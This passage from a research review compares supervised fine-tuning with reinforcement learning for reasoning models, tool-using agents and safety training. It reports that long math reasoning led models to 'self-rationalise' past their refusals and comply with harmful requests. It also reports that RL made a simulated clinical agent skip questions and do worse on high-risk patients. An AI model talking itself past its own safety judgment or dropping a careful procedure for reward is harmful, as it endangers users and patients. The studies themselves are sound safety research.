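Training on NuminaMath made the model worse at everything in the table, even mathematics, and longer training brought little or no recovery. Several earlier studies of SFT used this dataset, so some of the evidence for memorisation may reflect NuminaMath rather than SFT in general. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the second and third mathematics datasets to quality, but the datasets also differ in authorship, since a model from the student's own family wrote the better one. In their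 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe work by Chandra and colleagues in which chains of thought paraphrased by a language model could train better reasoners than manually constructed ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors. Models may learn more easily from text that resembles what models write.

The Countdown result is the hardest to explain by memorisation. The game involves only basic arithmetic, yet training on it nearly tripled the AIME score and improved performance in science and programming. The demonstrations contain many examples of trying a combination, finding that it fails and going back. This fits Wei and Kim's argument that a model needs training examples that back out of dead ends. The base model's knowledge also matters. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, gained less than one point in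 mathematics from the same demonstrations. Qwen3-14B-Base may have been pretrained on a lot of similar reasoning, in which case training on the game taught it when to use skills it already had.

Training on long chains of thought also has drawbacks. Training on the write-ups alone produced a model that followed instructions better, while including the long chains of thought made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

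Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, returned to the card game that gave rise to the slogan. They suspected that SFT models fail under a new rule because the instructions never change during training, so a model can ignore the part of the prompt that states the rule without being penalized. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then changed the instructions to require the digits 1 to 4. Both models scored zero. When the software still accepted the old words despite the new instructions, Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama 90%, which showed that the models could still play the game but were ignoring the new instructions.

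To fix this, they varied the prompt. In Sokoban, each example named the four moves with random words, and in the card game, the values of the face cards changed from example to example but never exceeded 10. Separately, they added chains of thought. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in percent. The third column of figures shows results under Chu and colleagues' test rule, and the last shows results on a larger Sokoban grid with two boxes instead of one.

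| Training | Cards, training rule | Cards, J = Q = K = 5 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Sokoban, digits for moves | Sokoban, harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 89 | 9 |
| Chains of thought | 95 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 28 |
| Both | 96 | 93 | 89 | 98 | 40 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 93 | 80 | 80 | 69 | 10 |

Varied prompts fixed the model's failures on the renamed moves, but they barely helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. The model had learned to read the rule but had never practised with numbers above 10, and it had to produce the formula without any working. Chains of thought raised the score from 6% to 86%, even though every training example counted the face cards as 10. Chu and colleagues had tried adding failed attempts and a checker's messages to their demonstrations, but they left out the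 reasoning in between, which seems to be what mattered.

Lin and colleagues' claim to have matched or surpassed RL needs some qualification. They chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on the tests themselves, which inflates every method's results. In Sokoban, they rewarded the RL model for choosing the same move as the expert, so an equally good alternative received almost no reward, and Llama trained with RL reached only 43% on the version of the game it had trained on. RL also beat the best SFT version of Llama on five-card hands, by 37% to 23%. The chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same two games.

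### One answer per problem or eight

There can also be too few demonstrations. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 competition math problems, generating eight rollouts for each. RL raised the model's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

Hou and colleagues built a conventional SFT dataset by sampling up to 128 answers to each problem from Qwen3-14B and keeping one correct answer where there was one. SFT on the resulting 15,607 examples matched RL in mathematics but scored 34.9 on the other tests. They built a second dataset in the same way using their RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was weaker than Qwen3-14B but produced answers closer to the student's own. SFT on this dataset scored 38.7 on the other tests, and the best mixture, 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B, scored 40.1.

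Two of the twelve tests distort this comparison. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a variant of it. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. The low scores suggest that the scoring software couldn't find an answer in most of the responses. Without these two tests, the averages are 44.7 for RL, 44.5 for the best mixture and 41.7 for Qwen3-14B's answers. Most of the gap that Hou and colleagues set out to explain therefore comes from two tests that the SFT models may have failed because of how their answers were formatted.

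They then enlarged the datasets in steps to match what RL had used:

- About 10,000 examples, with one correct answer for each problem that RL had solved at least once. This smaller set worked better outside mathematics than the set of 15,607, perhaps because it left out problems beyond the model's reach.
- 39,623 examples, with as many correct answers to each problem as RL had found. General reasoning came out only slightly below RL.
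- 138,264 examples, with 98,641 wrong answers added so that the total number of rollouts also matched.

The scores for the largest datasets depend heavily on who wrote the answers:

| Training | Average on twelve tests |
|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, all answers from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| SFT, half from each | 42.9 |
| SFT, 10% from the RL-trained model, 90% from Qwen3-14B | 41.3 |
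| SFT, all answers from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL. But SFT's lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, and they trained each model only once, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. A tie would still refute the claim that SFT can't generalise. When the experiment was repeated with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

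Training on the full set of answers instead of one per problem raised the score by 5.0 points when the RL-trained model wrote the answers, but by only 1.8 when Qwen3-14B did. Some of that difference may come from the training schedule. Hou and colleagues made a single pass at a low learning rate, the combination that gave Ren and colleagues their weakest transfer. But when Hou and colleagues held computation fixed, several passes over fewer answers did worse than one pass over all of them, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models and kinds of answers. Perhaps a model learns text close to its own style in one pass and benefits from new examples after that, but needs repetition to learn unfamiliar long reasoning.

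The benefit from wrong answers is surprising because the SFT loss makes everything in the dataset more probable, including the errors. Hou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check 10,000 of the wrong answers from each source, and it rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of them. They also replaced about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones, and the score hardly changed (43.4 against 43.7). Training on a solution that goes wrong only at the end can evidently help nearly as much as training on a correct one.

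Qwen3-32B labeled the methods in each solution to show what the extra answers added. The labels covered 138 methods, including completing the square, the pigeonhole principle and modular arithmetic. A few methods appear constantly, but most are rare. With one answer per problem, 101 methods occurred at least 100 times in the RL-trained model's data, and with eight answers 132 did. Some of that increase is automatic, because eight times as many answers would push more methods past 100 occurrences even if their proportions stayed the same.

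A second experiment gives better evidence. Hou and colleagues trained one model on the full mix of data and another on data without the rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers, while the second used them 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. So the rare methods carry over to other subjects, but MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and 68 more correct uses can account for only about half a percentage point of accuracy.

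Their mathematical model has a similar problem. Each question in the model has K correct answers, each reached by a different method, and the new test problems allow only one of those methods. For large K, a simple transformer trained by SFT does well if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations, and succeeds at most half the time if its share is 1/K or less. With K = 100, and ignoring constants, those thresholds are 22% and 1%. RL in the model learns all the methods equally. The result depends on each method's share, which stays roughly the same when more answers are drawn from the same source, so the model explains the value of varied data better than the value of more data. RL is also less even across methods in practice than in the proof, since Yue and colleagues found that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

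### Small models gain less

Good data and long training aren't enough for every model. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 for eight passes through the mathematics data. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 12.0% to 47.7% on the AIME but gained only two points in programming. The 1.7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse even at mathematics, falling from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems that are mostly easier than the AIME's. It also fell from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, although it gained almost 12 points on MMLU-Pro.

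The small model seems to have stayed in the long-winded phase that the large one passed through. Its AIME answers still averaged 29,900 tokens at the end of training, close to the limit. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early on and then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times. Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the smallest and largest models gave to a sample of the training text. The large model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small model predicted the calculations fairly well but was worse at predicting when the reasoning would change course.

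Results from another family of models point the same way. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data, and compared the SFT and RL versions at three sizes. These are the shares of test problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Parameters | SFT, one attempt | RL, one attempt | SFT, eight attempts | RL, eight attempts |
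|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17.8 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 94.3 |
| 13 billion | 64.9 | 81.0 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| 32 billion | 75.6 | 87.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 |

With one attempt, the gap shrinks from 56.5 points to 16.1 and then 12.1 as the models get larger. With eight attempts, it has nearly disappeared by 13 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues conclude that RL builds reasoning ability in small models but mostly raises the chance of success on a single attempt in large ones.

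The smallest model may have been erratic more than incapable. If it had a 17.8% chance on every problem, it would solve 79% of them at least once in eight attempts, not far above the actual 69%, so its failures are spread over most of the test instead of falling on the hard problems. The near-tie at larger sizes is partly because hardly any problems remain to be solved. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems, the gap with one attempt was 17 points at 13 billion parameters and still 16 at 32 billion. Ye and colleagues also compared finished models from successive stages of development, and the RL versions had received additional preference training, so the gap isn't due to RL alone.

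### SFT against RL on the same model

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems, with the same batch size, length limit and number of updates. The better of two GRPO versions scored 19.7% on the AIME, compared with 66.0% for SFT. It also scored lower on GPQA-Diamond (51.2% against 63.3%) and LiveCodeBench (44.0% against 55.1%). Results for instruction following and truthfulness were mixed.

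Ren and colleagues don't claim that this result shows SFT is better in general. They didn't match the two methods on total computation or number of tokens generated, and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. Their GRPO run was probably weak, given that Huan and colleagues' RL model beat SFT in mathematics with the same base model and teacher. SFT also had 20,480 complete solutions from a larger model to learn from, while GRPO received only a score for each of its own attempts.

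DeepSeek had reported a similar contrast in 2025 with far more RL. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and separately used SFT to train the same base model on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on the 32B model | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on examples from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

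SFT scored higher on every test. The examples covered science and programming as well as mathematics, so this is stronger evidence about how much a model can learn from demonstrations than about how well it handles unfamiliar subjects. DeepSeek concluded that a smaller model gains more from a strong teacher model than from its own large-scale RL. It also found that RL improved the distilled models further, and thought that surpassing the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more RL.

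### Where the good demonstrations came from

In each of these studies, RL had shaped the best demonstrations before SFT began:

| Study | Author of the best demonstrations | How that model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | SFT and RL |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B after RL (90%), Qwen3-14B (10%) | RL; distillation from larger Qwen3 models |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B after RL on each game | Distillation, then RL |
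| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL |

SFT depended most closely on RL in Hou and colleagues' case. The RL model that SFT was competing with produced almost all of their best dataset, so they had to run RL before SFT could match it. The case against the slogan still holds. If minimising the SFT loss always produced memorisation, a student of an RL-trained model would copy its solutions and still fail on other subjects. These students generalised to other subjects after learning from the RL model through text alone.

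The remaining claim is that short worked solutions of the kind found in ordinary datasets often fail to transfer. Training on NuminaMath did harm even after eight passes. These solutions seem to fail because they leave out the search for an answer, including the failed attempts. People rarely write that down, but models trained with RL do so at length. None of these studies tested long reasoning written by people, so they don't show whether good demonstrations require RL or just an author who shows all the working.

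Abdulsalam and colleagues came closest to testing SFT without an RL-trained teacher. They repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, and this eventually fell behind RL. The model was small and the puzzle artificial, but the result fits DeepSeek's experience. Together they suggest that RL, or something like it, may be needed to discover a better way of reasoning, and that SFT can then pass it on to other models with much less compute, provided they are strong enough to learn it.

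## Why do demonstrations cover fewer of the situations an agent meets?

Demonstrations contain only the situations that an expert's choices led to, and an agent working with tools, websites, code or people will sometimes reach situations the expert didn't. It can often handle these by combining things it learned separately, and some SFT agents do about as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. The more serious gaps are situations or actions that the demonstrations leave out altogether. RL can fill some of these gaps, but only if the training environment contains the situation and the agent sometimes tries the right action.

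### Missing combinations and missing parts

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and each case has six decision points with four possible situations at each. At the first, for example, the order may be delivered, delayed, lost or cancelled. That makes 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, of which 1,000 demonstrations can cover at most 24%. If the cases are drawn at random, some will repeat, and the demonstrations will cover about 22%. With ten decision points there are over a million combinations, and 1,000 demonstrations cover less than 0.1% of them.

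These figures overstate the problem if the agent can learn each decision separately. It then has only 6 × 4 = 24 situations to learn, and each demonstration covers six of them. Twenty random demonstrations have a 93% chance of covering all 24. If one demonstration deals with a lost order and another with an expired card, the agent may be able to help a customer who has both problems.

But experts don't produce random demonstrations. Suppose that at every decision point after the first, one of the four situations arises only after a mistake at the previous point. A careful expert never reaches those situations, so five of the 24 stay missing however many demonstrations the developer collects. An agent that makes such a mistake 5% of the time will reach at least one of them in about 23% of its cases, and its errors begin to compound there.

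*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much an agent trained on demonstrations can disagree with the expert in the situations it reaches. Let d(s) be how often the agent reaches situation s, μ(s) how often the training data contain it, and C the largest value of d(s)/μ(s). The agent's disagreement with the expert over the situations it reaches, measured by KL divergence, is at most C times its disagreement over the situations in the data. If a situation makes up 5% of the agent's steps but 0.1% of the data, C is at least 50. If the data never contain a situation the agent reaches, no finite C exists and the bound no longer limits the disagreement. The agent may still do the right thing there, because a language model can also draw on its pretraining.

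Combining skills may take practice too. *h1* (2025) uses a simplified model of long tasks in which success at each step depends on a basic skill that all steps share and a separate skill for working at that length. One assumption of the model is that training on shorter tasks can't improve the second skill. If that is true, an agent could know all 24 refund situations and still fail at six in a row. The experiments below suggest that the assumption is too pessimistic for some tasks.

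### SFT agents on familiar and changed tasks

ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, has one test set in rooms like those used for training and another in unseen rooms. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) reports that one SFT agent scored 62.1% in the familiar rooms and 58.2% in the unseen ones. Another did better in the unseen rooms, scoring 76.1% there and 67.1% in the familiar ones.

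Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, found larger drops. They also tested tool use with BFCLv3, in which an agent carries out requests by calling functions. Their 125 demonstrations all came from its basic tasks, where the agent has all the tools and information it needs. In the changed tasks, a tool or a detail is missing, or the agent must find what it needs among hundreds of irrelevant files or records. The table gives success rates in percent.

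| | Familiar tasks, after SFT | Changed tasks, before SFT | Changed tasks, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | 5.5 | 74.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1 | 4.7 | 64.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5 | 18.8 | 63.3 |
| Tool use, Llama-3.2-3B | 21.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Tool use, Qwen-2.5-7B | 26.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Tool use, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

Most of what the agents learned in ALFWorld carried over to new rooms, which mainly rearrange familiar objects and actions. In tool use, almost nothing the two larger models learned carried over to the changed tasks. Those tasks require things that no demonstration contained, such as noticing that no available tool can do the job. A model that has only seen complete sets of tools has had no reason to learn to check for a missing one. On the tasks with a missing tool, SFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 8.0% to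 1.3%. However, the scores fit a test of 75 tasks, so this is a fall of only five successes, from six to one, and Qwen's score rose slightly.

### SFT against RL

Zhang and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same models, both with and without SFT first. One of the tests was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. These are success rates on the standard tests:

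| | Before training | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 41.8 | 3.9 | 82.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 | 84.4 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 47.3 | 0.8 | 80.5 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 92.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.8 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 93.8 |

In ALFWorld, SFT and RL performed about equally well. In WebShop, RL beat SFT with Qwen but failed almost completely with both Llama models. Qwen wasn't much better at the start, but it occasionally completed a purchase. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero even on a measure that gives partial credit, which left RL with practically nothing to reinforce. After SFT on human demonstrations, the same model reached 80.5% with RL. Combining the two methods took more training than using either alone, so part of the gain may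 come from the extra updates.

These tests don't show whether RL agents cope better with changed tasks. Qiao and colleagues did test this, using Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Each agent trained for 100 steps. Some spent the first 40 on a warm-up, and all the agents in this table finished with RL:

| Training | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
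|---|---|---|
| RL throughout | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| RL warm-up, then RL | 76.5 | 59.6 |
| SFT on a teacher's runs, then RL | 80.3 | 61.9 |
| Teacher's advice on the agent's own runs, then RL | 96.7 | 68.2 |

The first and second rows both use RL from start to finish, but the second scored 10 points lower in ALFWorld. The SFT result lies between them, so the experiment doesn't clearly show whether SFT or RL is the better starting point. A second version of the SFT warm-up scored 87.8%, slightly above both RL runs.

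The last row is more informative about coverage. Its warm-up used a form of on-policy distillation, which trained the agent on the tokens that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, would have chosen, with the same kind of loss as SFT. The main difference from the SFT warm-up was that the examples came from situations the agent had got itself into, including its failed actions, and this raised the score in the unseen ALFWorld rooms by 16 points. But distillation wasn't enough on its own, since an agent that trained this way for all 100 steps, with no RL, reached only 53.5%.

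### Learning from actions the expert didn't take

Zhang and colleagues argue that expert data cover a narrow range of scenarios and don't show an agent the results of its own actions. RL would show it those results, but many environments give no usable reward. For example, a website may accept a form without indicating whether the agent filled in every field correctly. They propose a method called early experience, which trains the agent on the consequences of its actions without scoring them.

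At each step of a demonstration, the agent tries several actions that the expert didn't take and records what happens. ALFWorld's demonstrations contain 21,031 steps. Eight alternatives at each, plus the expert's own action, gave 189,279 records. Zhang and colleagues used such records in two ways:

- In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message that follows an invalid date. It then trains on the demonstrations as usual.
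- In self-reflection, the model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the action. In one WebShop example, the expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15 and the alternative is a red one for $30. The explanation points out that the red shirt exceeds the $20 budget.

Both methods beat plain SFT for all three models on all eight tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, success on WebShop rose from 47.3% to 58.6% with world modelling and 58.2% with self-reflection. In ALFWorld's unseen rooms, it rose from 63.3% to 78.1% with world modelling and 72.7% with self-reflection, which recovers much of the drop. The same model gained only about one point in the changed tool-use tasks. RL also worked better after these methods, reaching 91.4% on WebShop after world modelling, compared with 80.5% after SFT.

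Seeing the real consequences of alternative actions seems essential. Training the model on its own explanations of the expert's actions, written without trying any alternatives, cut its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%.

Early experience goes only one step off the expert's path, though. The model learns what follows a mistake, but it learns to take only the expert's actions in the expert's situations, so its training includes no examples of recovery. Trying eight actions from one position also requires the agent to return to that position, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a live website once an order has gone through.

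### RL agents have gaps too

An RL agent explores only the environments it trains in. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a separate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent in each of five environments, then tested each agent in all five. Scores rose by an average of 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others.

RL generalized well within one environment. An agent trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Transfer between environments depended on what they had in common. Training on questions that require a search engine raised the WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one had learned to search for the key details.

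Training in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, cut the agent's WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the agent never met a situation without a list, however much it explored. Xi and colleagues think it came to depend on the list. In one example of a search question, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept issuing nearly identical searches, got the same results each time, and failed.

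Xi and colleagues' results show that developers using RL still need to choose varied training situations. Training in several environments helped. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft, a crafting game, scored 82.5% on TextCraft and kept its WebShop score almost unchanged at 86.3%. The study trained no SFT agents, so it doesn't show whether RL transfers better or worse than SFT.

### A clinical agent that stops asking

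A well-chosen set of demonstrations can also teach a careful procedure that RL then wears away. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this with MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, in simulated cases. The model starts with an incomplete case, may ask about one finding at a time, and ends by choosing an action such as approving a prescription or starting emergency treatment. Its score is

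R = U − 0.03 · n,

where U is the value of the chosen action for that patient's hidden condition and n is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81. Because the cases are artificial, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible sequence of questions for each.

In the first task, the model reviews requests to refill medication. Murphy and Saenz trained it with SFT on 800 ideal conversations, then with GRPO, using either the plain score or a version that adds credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. The scores below exclude this credit.

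| | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| SFT, then RL with the plain score | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| SFT, then RL with credit for questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

SFT had already taught the model most of the safe procedure. It made the model ask more questions, which helped in high-risk cases but was unnecessary for patients with nothing wrong. RL raised the average score but made the model worse at high-risk cases than it was before any training. Asking 1.5 fewer questions accounts for only 0.045 points, less than half of the improvement with the plain score, so much of the rest probably came from final decisions that suited the common cases better.

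The exact figures are uncertain because only seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk and each method was trained only once. An early checkpoint of the version with credit for questions still scored 0.205 on high-risk cases, which suggests that stopping training sooner would have preserved the procedure.

The second task is to assess patients with chest or abdominal pain. Murphy and Saenz removed high-risk cases from the SFT data to see whether RL could make up for their absence. When they removed every high-risk case, the model didn't choose emergency treatment in any sampled conversation. RL would have had no examples of that choice to reinforce, so Murphy and Saenz treat this model as unsuitable for RL.

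They also tried a milder version that kept 30% of the high-risk examples. This model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its conversations. In every high-risk case, at least one of twelve attempts was close to the best possible, but its typical attempt was poor. They tried two forms of RL on it, one that gave credit for useful questions and one that trained the questioning and the final decision separately.

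| | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | High-risk cases with a near-best attempt | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with few high-risk examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 3.0 |
| Then RL with credit for questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 | 2.2 |
| Then RL with separate phases | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 | 4.3 |

Both forms of RL made the worst outcomes less common, but the model mostly lost its ability to find the correct procedure. One version asked patients too few questions, while the other asked too many and rarely made near-best attempts, even for patients with nothing seriously wrong. High-risk patients made up only 7% of the test cases. If they were similarly rare in training, most updates came from patients for whom a different habit earned more reward.

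Both runs used modified training rewards, so another form of RL might have done better. The patients were also simulated, with yes-or-no findings and values that the researchers chose. The study is therefore evidence about how training changes an agent's habits, but it can't establish whether any of these agents would be safe with real patients.

### When exploration is worth its cost

Exploration can widen coverage if the agent already succeeds sometimes and its successes are rewarded. By Qiao and colleagues' formula, an agent with success rate p needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is 300 runs at a rate of 1% and 30,000 at 0.01%. If the agent never succeeds, more runs won't help, and someone has to supply the missing behaviour. In WebShop, 1,571 human demonstrations supplied it for the Llama models. Murphy and Saenz suggest adding targeted high-risk examples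 for the clinical agent, though they haven't tested this.

Each run also needs an environment that works. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents by RL without prior SFT, and much of the work was engineering. For WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, the team had to run many browsers in parallel and reset every site after each attempt. They also fixed memory leaks that crashed or destabilised long training runs in two other simulators.

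The gains from this effort varied. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score in ScienceWorld rose from 1.5 to 50.5, but success on WebArena rose only from 9.8% to 26.0%. More exploration also didn't always help. In a search task, agents allowed ten turns from the start improved quickly before their performance collapsed, while agents limited to five were stable but levelled off. Starting with short interactions and gradually lengthening them worked best.

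Developers also have to tune the reward. In Murphy and Saenz's third task, choosing a dose of anticoagulant, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 nats and carried a penalty of 0.03 points. Credit for reducing uncertainty therefore had to be about 0.03/0.33 = 0.09 points per nat to offset the penalty. With credit at 0.03 points per nat, the agent asked 1.2 questions per case. It asked 2.7 at 0.1 and 4.1 at 0.2, while the best policy asked about three. A developer with no exact solution to compare against would have to find the right setting by inspecting conversations. A GRPO run also took six to eight hours, compared with half an hour for SFT.

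If a developer can identify the missing situation, adding demonstrations of it is usually easier than having the agent explore. Lin and colleagues closed one such gap in Sokoban just by varying the names of the moves. Exploration makes more sense when an agent's mistakes are too varied to list and a simulator with a reliable score already exists, as it often does for code that comes with tests. But an agent can learn to handle a situation this way only if the simulator produces it. An agent could not have learned from BabyAI how to manage without a list of actions, and a clinical simulator without emergencies would leave the same gap as demonstrations without them.

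## Does supervised safety training hold beyond its own examples?

Supervised safety training often works on requests that its examples didn't cover, but how well it works depends on the examples. In one experiment, about 1,000 demonstrations doubled a reasoning model's safety score on new questions, while another dataset left the score unchanged. RL did better in direct comparisons, sometimes only slightly. The largest improvements came from training text that explained why the safe behaviour was right, and models could learn from it through SFT alone.

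### How training on mathematics weakens refusals

A model can become less safe through training that has nothing to do with safety. Ren and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B on long mathematics solutions. The models improved at science and programming, but all three also complied substantially more often with harmful requests from the HEx-PHI collection. A response counted as compliance only if GPT-4.1 rated it 5, the most harmful rating. Compliance rose much less when the models were trained on the final write-ups alone. Both datasets covered the same mathematics, so most of the increase seems to come from the long reasoning.

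Before SFT, the models often refused harmful requests briefly and directly. Afterwards, a typical response began with warnings, gave a justification such as "for educational purposes", and ended with harmful details and caveats. Ren and colleagues call this self-rationalisation and searched for it using fixed rules. They found it in 67.3% of responses after training with chains of thought, 31.0% after training without them, and 6.3% of the base model's responses. During training with chains of thought, the frequency of self-rationalisation was almost perfectly correlated with the rate of compliance (r = 0.979).

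These figures don't prove that self-rationalisation causes compliance. Longer responses give the rules more text to match, and two quantities that both change during training are often correlated. But the model trained without chains of thought showed no such relationship, which makes coincidence less likely. Ren and colleagues suggest that long mathematics solutions teach a model to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and the model treats its own reluctance to help as another obstacle. If so, the loss of safety is a side effect of successful generalisation, unlike the forgetting that occurs when SFT overwrites old skills.

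*Beyond SFT* reports a similar effect within a single model, Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or write a chain of thought first. The researchers tested it on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions covering seven kinds of harm. A reward model scored each response from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). On questions about deception, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 when it answered directly and 0.71 when it reasoned first. Both scores come from the same trained model, so the reasoning must account for the difference.

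### Safety demonstrations against RL

The usual remedy is SFT on safety demonstrations with long chains of thought. *Beyond SFT* compares SFT on three such datasets, STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1, with an RL run that used STAR-1's prompts but not its answers and scored responses with a reward model. Besides AttaQ, the researchers used AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 risks, as judged by GPT-4o. The last two columns show percent accuracy on science questions and competition mathematics.

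| | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 39.6 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| **Qwen3-8B, thinking on** | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
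| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL scored highest on safety for both models, but the choice of SFT dataset mattered far more than the choice between SFT and RL. For the DeepSeek model, switching the SFT dataset from SafeChain to STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39, and switching from SFT on STAR-1 to RL added 0.02. RL's lead was larger on AIR-Bench, at 0.07 for both models. For Qwen3-8B, RL also raised refusal rates in nearly every AIR-Bench category, while SFT on STAR-1 made the model less safe in a few, including defamation.

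Fine-tuning on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B much less safe. *Beyond SFT* attributes SafeChain's poor results to noisier, less strictly filtered answers. Such answers could easily hurt a model that already scored 0.73, because SFT trains it to imitate them even where its own answers were better. The researchers also made five passes through STAR-1 but only one through each of the other datasets, because longer training on those badly damaged the models' reasoning.

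*Beyond SFT* also concludes that safety SFT often weakens reasoning. That holds for R2D-R1, which lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score by 14 points, but the evidence that STAR-1 weakens reasoning is weak. SFT on STAR-1 slightly raised both models' AIME scores. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B scored higher after SFT on STAR-1 than after RL, which lowered its score. RL's biggest gain in reasoning, 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, is about one problem out of 30.

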